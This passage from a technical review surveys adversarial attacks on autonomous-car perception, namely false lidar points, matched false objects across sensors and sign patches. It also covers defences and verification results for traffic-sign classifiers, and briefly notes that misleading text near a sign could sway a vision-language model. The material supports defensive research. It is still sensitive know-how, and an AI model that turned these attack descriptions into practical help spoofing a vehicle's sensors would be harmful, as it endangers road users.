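Fusion also relies on false evidence from one sensor conflicting with true evidence from another. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the frustum attack, which avoids this conflict by changing only the lidar data. A camera detection gives an object's direction much more precisely than its distance. The attacker adds a few tens of lidar points in the same direction as a real object but at the wrong distance, so the false points match the camera's correct detection.

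The attack requires no knowledge of the perception software, and it compromised all three fusion designs tested, as well as lidar-only detectors. Against a speed-limit sign, it might change where the car places the sign on the road, and so where the limit begins, but it would not change the number the car reads.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors with a single object. They argue that fusion protects a car only if an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once, and that an object's shape can be used against both camera and lidar because it determines how the object looks and where its lidar points fall. They searched for a shape that fused systems would miss, 3D-printed it and recorded the print with real sensors. They report that the attack also transferred between fusion methods. Printing on a sign's face cannot fool both sensors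 in this way, but attachments that change the sign's outline might.

A more recent attack creates a false object in both sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, chose a point 20–40 m ahead of the car, added lidar points there in the shape of a car or pedestrian, and inserted a matching picture at the corresponding place in the camera image. The target system attaches image features to each lidar point before detecting objects, so the false points received matching false image features. In log-odds, +2 from the camera and +3 from the lidar add up to +5, so the system would assign a probability of over 99% to an object that does not exist.

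The system reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes from KITTI, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. However, Khan and Hasan edited recorded data and built no attack hardware. On a road, the attacker would have to aim an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer at a moving car and synchronize their effects to within a fraction of a second. The system's final detector, PointPillars, can find objects from lidar points alone, so the injected points might have been enough without the picture. A run without the picture would show how much the false agreement contributed.

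In principle, an attacker could also disrupt fusion by delaying the camera or lidar data without altering its contents, because fusion assumes that both describe the same moment. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m in a tenth of a second, the time between scans for a typical lidar. If a sign stands 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side, a lidar scan that arrives one cycle late would place it about 35 cm from its position in the image, nearly half the width of a 0.75 m sign. The attacker would need access to the car's internal network, which someone who only puts stickers on signs does not have.

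### Cameras combined with radar

Radar is far more common than lidar on ordinary cars, so its value as a second sensor matters at least as much as lidar's. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion models on nuScenes data. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate depth.

The researchers changed one sensor's data at a time. They applied eight kinds of blur and lens distortion to the camera images. Some imitate dirt on the lens, and others imitate known attacks, such as using sound to shake a camera's stabiliser or placing an extra lens in front of the camera. They changed the radar data by altering the measured distances, removing points or adding false ones. The table gives the mean AP of the two object detectors under the strongest setting of each change.

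| Change | RADIANT, before | RADIANT, after | CRN, before | CRN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.473 | 0.353 |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.473 | 0.354 |
| Camera: extra lens | 0.363 | 0.270 | 0.473 | 0.366 |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.575 | 0.530 |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
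| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 0.380 | 0.372 | 0.575 | 0.537 |

The scores without an attack differ between the camera and radar tests, so their losses are only roughly comparable. One of the depth models has the same starting error in both tests, so its results can be compared more directly. The strongest vertical blur raised its mean error about fivefold, from 2.04 to 10.42, while a 200% error in the radar distances raised it by only 13%.

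Almost every strong camera distortion lowered the object detectors' scores by about a quarter. Zhou and colleagues distorted images from only the front one of the six cameras on the nuScenes cars. The losses probably level off because the front view was already useless and the other views were intact. If so, the loss in the direction of travel, where a car needs to detect signs, was much greater than a quarter.

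Zhou and colleagues attribute radar's small influence to the way these models use it. The camera usually proposes the objects, and the system keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter protects the system from false radar points, but it also leaves radar little chance to restore an object the camera has missed.

The camera changes were not optimised against the models. A blur degrades the whole image, while an adversarial patch is designed to cause one particular error and may leave the rest of the image sharp. The results show how heavily these models depend on the camera, but they are weak evidence about stickers. The study also had no camera-only models for comparison, so it doesn't show whether adding radar made the systems more robust.

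### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sensors | Attack | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Small optimised changes to one sensor | Fused and single-sensor detectors | Fusion more robust |
| Cheng and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Optimised patch in the camera image | The same detector with and without the patch | A patch on the target defeated all five |
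| Khan and Hasan | Camera and lidar | Matching false objects in both sensors | Share of false objects detected | 85.5% detected |
| Zhou and colleagues | Camera and radar | Blur, lens effects or altered radar points | The same model with and without the change | Camera changes did most damage |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked whether a fused detector does better than a camera alone, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether it can still fail, so the answer to both questions can be yes.

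The attacks also differ in strength. The 2020 study allowed only small changes, and its training attacks moved colours by at most two levels, whereas the 2023 study let the attacker print anything inside the patch. A clean second sensor may well outweigh a slight distortion but not a patch that overwhelms the camera features. These two cases correspond to −2 and −4 in the worked example.

A detector's architecture determines how far an attack's effects spread and which sensor can correct the other. Of five detectors, a patch on the road affected only the two whose image networks relate distant parts of the picture. The camera-radar detectors rely mainly on the camera, so attacking it does more harm than attacking the radar. If each sensor could propose objects independently, a camera attack would be less able to hide objects, but the system would be more vulnerable to false lidar or radar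 points.

The metric can also hide a successful attack. When Cheng and colleagues patched one vehicle, its average score across the five detectors fell from 0.727 to 0.151, while mean AP for the other objects in the scene barely changed. Averaging over the whole scene might therefore make the attack look weak. The same would happen with an attack on a single stop sign in a street full of cars.

Qualcomm's sign detector seems closer to the camera-led designs because it searches the camera image and uses lidar as an aid. Its lidar maps might still direct the network to a plate that a sticker has disguised, but it is untested whether that would be enough for the detector to report a sign.

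A separate lidar check might be more useful against hiding attacks. It would flag any sign-like plate that the lidar finds but the camera has not read, so that the car could slow down or tell the driver that it may have missed a sign. Its value would depend on how many of the flagged plates are advertisements, direction boards or the backs of other signs, since frequent false alarms would make drivers ignore it. The check would not catch a 40 km/h sign that the camera reads as 60, because the camera has still read a sign there.

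## Whether defences tested on small sign images carry over

A defence has to work against every change within the perturbation budget, because an attacker needs only one that fools the model. A defence that does well on a benchmark can therefore fail on a car with the same vulnerability.

Image size alone can cause such a failure. A median filter, a simple defence, removes fine detail by replacing each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 block around it. On a 0.75 m sign, this block spans about 7 cm when the sign is 32 pixels wide in the image, but only 2.3 cm when it is 96 pixels wide, so a pattern that the filter removes at long range may survive at close range. Other defences depend on the kind of attack or on the list of signs, both of which differ between a benchmark and a road.

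### Training on descriptions of signs

Adversarial training needs attacked images and often lowers accuracy on clean ones. LAMDA, the defence that MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose, uses written descriptions instead:

1. NVILA, a vision-language model, describes the appearance of each type of sign from training images.
2. A text encoder turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into vectors, so that similar texts have similar vectors.
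3. During training, an extra loss (L_align) pulls the classifier's image features towards the description of the correct sign.
4. Another loss (L_proto) gives partial credit to signs with similar names.

The total loss is L + λ·L_align + μ·L_proto, where L is the ordinary classification loss and the weights λ and μ are both 1 in the main tests. After training, the researchers discard the text vectors, so the finished classifier is as fast as an ordinary one.

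In the LAMDA experiments, four networks were trained on clean images from GTSRB and the 16-class LISA subset, then tested on images altered by light, shadows or RP2 patches. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without LAMDA, then with it.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Light | Shadow | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 99.99 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
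| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 99.99 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 99.5 → 99.99 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 74.4 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 99.99 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 99.3 → 99.1 | 48.4 → 50.9 | 61.6 → 66.3 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 42.3 → 55.5 | 58.4 → 64.8 | 56.8 → 64.6 |
| LISA, Swin-T | 98.7 → 99.6 | 40.8 → 52.1 | 60.5 → 65.1 | 53.0 → 55.1 |
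| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 → 99.8 | 43.3 → 44.7 | 60.2 → 70.3 | 43.6 → 46.5 |

LAMDA raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, network and dataset, by 5.4 percentage points on average, but the networks still misread between a fifth and just over half of the attacked images. The content of the descriptions seems to matter. The original descriptions raised ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed GTSRB images by 12.5 points, but irrelevant text lowered it by 6.4.

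All four networks scored a surprisingly high 99.99% on clean GTSRB images, above the 99.71% entry on the public leaderboard. The test images may have been easier than the official ones, for example if the training and test sets shared photographs of the same physical signs.

Each of the nine rival defences lowered accuracy in at least one combination. They included JPEG compression, median filtering, dropout and randomised smoothing, which combines the predictions for several noisy copies of an image. But some did better than LAMDA in some cases. For example, reducing the number of brightness levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on patched GTSRB images by 9.0 points, compared with 1.9 for LAMDA. Randomised smoothing lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy on LISA by 71.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that they tuned each rival. The researchers left out adversarial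 training because it uses attacked images, so the comparison doesn't show whether LAMDA beats the most widely used defence.

More importantly, nobody attacked the LAMDA networks directly. The altered images all came from gtsrb-cnn and lisa-cnn, so the results show only that LAMDA weakens transfer attacks. Nothing in the finished LAMDA classifier would prevent an attacker with a copy of it from calculating its loss in the usual way. The shadow and light attacks don't need the network's internals, so the researchers could have run both by querying the defended networks. They leave attacks that do use the internals to future work.

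Transfer attacks are still a realistic threat to production cars, so the result has some value, but the physical test is much too small to settle the matter. The researchers put two printed bars on a 35 mph speed-limit sign and photographed it from only four distances, between 0.76 and 4.58 m. Across the four networks, LAMDA raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16.

LAMDA might also help least with mistaking one speed limit for another, the most important error for these signs. Its name-based loss trains the network to treat "speed limit 50" and "speed limit 60" as similar, which could make them easier to confuse. This is a guess, because the published accuracies don't separate these errors from others.

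### Training on natural changes

Robey develops a different approach, model-based training, for natural changes such as brightness or weather. A generator G learns to produce a changed version of an image, and a setting δ controls the change. The classifier f then learns from the versions it finds hardest:

minimise the average of max L(f(G(x, δ)), y) over the training images, where the maximum is over the allowed settings δ

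This is adversarial training with different limits on the attacker. The attacker can't change pixels independently, but can darken the whole image far more than a limit of 8/255 per pixel would allow.

The principle should work at any resolution, since darkness affects large and small images in much the same way. The trained generator probably won't carry over so easily, because a generator for cropped signs was not trained to produce a street at dusk with headlights. Robey tested the method on CURE-TSR, a traffic-sign dataset with conditions such as snow, haze and a dirty lens, but its images are also crops. The training also gives no particular protection against stickers unless the generator can produce them.

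### Checking colour, shape, symbol and text

A classifier can also identify a sign from its attributes. In a neural probabilistic circuit, one network estimates attributes such as colour and shape, and a separate probability model works out which sign they fit:

P(sign | image) = sum over all attribute combinations a of P(a | image) × P(sign | a)

Suppose an attack makes a red no-entry sign look blue to the network. The network still gets the other attributes right, but a blue no-entry sign is so unusual that the model may choose a different sign. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) addresses this by also counting attribute combinations close to a sign's normal ones as evidence for that sign.

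How many wrong attributes the method can tolerate depends on d, the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ:

tolerated errors = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down

If two signs differ in three attributes, a reading with one error is still closer to the correct sign. If they differ in two, the reading may be equally close to both. If they differ in only one, a single error can turn one sign into the other.

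On the full GTSRB, with colour, shape, symbol and text as the attributes, d is 1 and the method tolerates no errors. For example, a 50 km/h sign and a 60 km/h sign differ only in their text. Adding more types of sign can't increase d, because the pairs that differ in only one attribute would still be there.

Chen and Zhao therefore tested a subset in which they merged 29 sign types into four groups: speed limits, warnings, directions and the priority-road sign. This raised d to 3, which allows one wrong attribute. It also made the task much easier, because all eight speed limits count as the same class, so an attack that causes a 50 sign to be classified as a 60 would not register as an error.

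The researchers used the attribute network's internals to attack it directly, changing each pixel by at most 0.03 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method was 99.5% accurate on clean images. Under small attacks, it did better than two older designs that also reason from attributes, but its advantage shrank as the limit on pixel changes grew. It did about as well as the ordinary circuit throughout.

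The advantage faded because an attack on one attribute also disturbed the others. Every diamond-shaped sign in the subset is white, for instance, so the network may use shape to judge colour. The method worked much better on images made of five handwritten digits, where each digit is an attribute. At the 0.11 limit, it kept more than 80% accuracy, while the ordinary circuit fell below 40%. Each digit occupies its own part of the image, which probably makes it harder for an attack on one digit to disturb the others.

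Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced the spread on signs and made the method more robust at every limit tested. Attributes from separate sources, such as a sign's shape from lidar or the expected speed limit from a map, might also help. Chen and Zhao also mention repeating an attribute to increase d, but copies read from the same pixels would presumably fail together.

### Proving that no small change works

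Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed change alters a model's answer. For an image x and a per-pixel limit ε, the claim is

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

A verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron could take under the allowed changes. If the correct label always scores highest, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases. The number of cases can double with each split, so the time needed can grow exponentially.

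Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, created a local robustness test for traffic-sign classifiers. They trained three compact classifiers, in which most weights are +1 or −1, on GTSRB. They also tested two of the classifiers on Belgian and Chinese signs.

| Image size | Colour values | Parameters | Accuracy, German signs | Accuracy, Belgian signs | Accuracy, Chinese signs |
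|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 2,700 | 1.01 million | 81.5% | Not given | Not given |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 0.91 million | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.78 million | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |

The networks became a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools. The benchmark has 45 cases, made from three test images for each network and five limits on how much each pixel can change (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255). Each tool has eight minutes per case. In 2023, only four of seven tools could handle any of the cases. The best, α,β-CROWN, answered 39, but three of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

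The benchmark was still in use in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and in the following year's contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN solved 43 of the 45 cases. In all 43, the tool found a change that made the network fail, and it proved none of the 45 cases robust.

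Nine of the cases allowed a change of at most one brightness level, and at least seven of these must be among the 43. However, the images were chosen at random, and the 30-pixel network misreads almost one clean image in five, so it may have misread some of them before any change.

The table compares these results with α,β-CROWN's results on other image benchmarks in the 2025 contest.

| Benchmark | Values that may change | Proved robust | Broken | Total cases |
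|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB classifiers | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 45 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| Small YOLO detector, 52 × 52 images | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 72 |
| VGGNet16, 224 × 224 images | 1–150,528 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 6 |

At these sizes, how the network was trained seems to matter at least as much as image size. The small YOLO has about as many inputs as the sign classifiers, but its designers used adversarial training, whereas Postovan and Erașcu chose their networks mainly for accuracy and compactness. VGGNet16 takes much larger images, but some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change.

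The Collins Aerospace network has about as many inputs as there are colour values in a 640 × 640 image, the size that YOLO v5 uses. The tools disproved robustness in all six cases, so this benchmark contains no successful proof at that size. A full frame from Zenseact's camera has about 25 million colour values, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest sign image in the contest.

A proof also covers only one stored image, and every frame on the road is new. A camera that takes 20 images a second would record 9,600 frames in the eight minutes allowed for one case. Developers could verify a sample of images before releasing a car, but that would only give them an estimate of how often the network is robust.

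The limits in these proofs also exclude most physical attacks. For example, a black sticker on a white sign changes pixels by much more than 15 levels. Proofs about movement are just as narrow. In MetaRoom, an indoor benchmark with 32 × 56 images, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 cases, but the movement limits were tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, a car at 48 km/h moves about 67 cm between frames.

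Verifying robustness to a change controlled by only a few settings is more promising. One contest benchmark attaches a generator like those in model-based training to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 65 of its 72 cases. The same approach could verify a sign classifier against a sticker of fixed design placed anywhere on the sign. But the proof would apply only to changes that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a different sticker.

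### Detectors, other countries and whole approaches

| Defence | Where it has been tested | What a car adds |
|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | Crops of 43 German or 16 American sign types, with transfer attacks | Imprecise crops, missed signs and attacks on the model itself |
| Model-based training | Natural changes to cropped signs | Whole scenes and deliberately designed patterns |
| Attribute checks | Four groups of German signs, with white-box attacks | Signs that differ in only one attribute |
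| Verification | Per-pixel changes to images up to 64 × 64 | Stickers, larger frames and a constant supply of new images |

The VNN-COMP test of a small YOLO detector is the closest of these tests to a defence against hiding attacks. A proof means that after any allowed change to the input, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. But the model is a general object detector, and a frame from Zenseact's camera has about 3,000 times as many pixels as the model's input.

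Another entry, cctsdb-yolo, seems from its name to involve Chinese traffic-sign detection. α,β-CROWN proved 11 of its cases and found counterexamples to 28, with only two input values allowed to vary. Kaulen and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark, so it's unclear what those two values represent.

There is better evidence for adversarial training on full scenes. In REAP, it made detectors much more resistant to the small patch, but two of the three remained vulnerable to the large patches. It had mixed effects on fused models.

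Even without an attack, the 64-pixel network's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on Belgian signs and 15 on Chinese ones. The ranking also changed, with the 48-pixel network doing better on Chinese signs. These tests leave out the hardest part of moving to another country, signs with no German equivalent, because Postovan and Erașcu kept only the classes that also exist in GTSRB (23 of 62 in Belgium and 15 of 58 in China). Such signs would need new training images, and LAMDA and the attribute method would also need new descriptions or labels.

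A defence's benefit over a whole approach can also differ greatly from its benefit at a single chance to memorise a sign. Suppose that the car in the earlier example, which has about 4.5 such chances, has a defence that halves an attack's success rate per chance from 80% to 40%. By the same formulas, the share of approaches on which a hiding attack succeeds would fall from 37% to about 2%, but the share for a false sign would fall only from 99.9% to about 90%. Spatial memorisation already gives some accidental protection against hiding attacks, so a defence for such a car should be particularly good at rejecting false signs.

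### Vision-language models that read signs

Some researchers hope that vision-language models will be harder to fool than ordinary sign classifiers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues write that they designed LAMDA after observing "strong robustness" in such models against unseen attacks, and they cite their own 2025 study. The LAMDA experiments test only ordinary image networks trained with the help of text, so they don't measure the robustness of vision-language models. An improvement of a few points in a small classifier is weak evidence of how a car run by a vision-language model would respond to an altered sign.

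A vision-language model that resists unseen attacks might still be fooled by a pattern designed specifically for it. These models can also read text, which might help them recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, but misleading words on or near a sign could influence their answer. Speed is another obstacle, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues wanted to transfer the robustness to compact networks that can run in real time. A useful test would place altered signs in full street scenes and record what the car decides to do, because a model could describe a sign correctly and still choose the wrong action.
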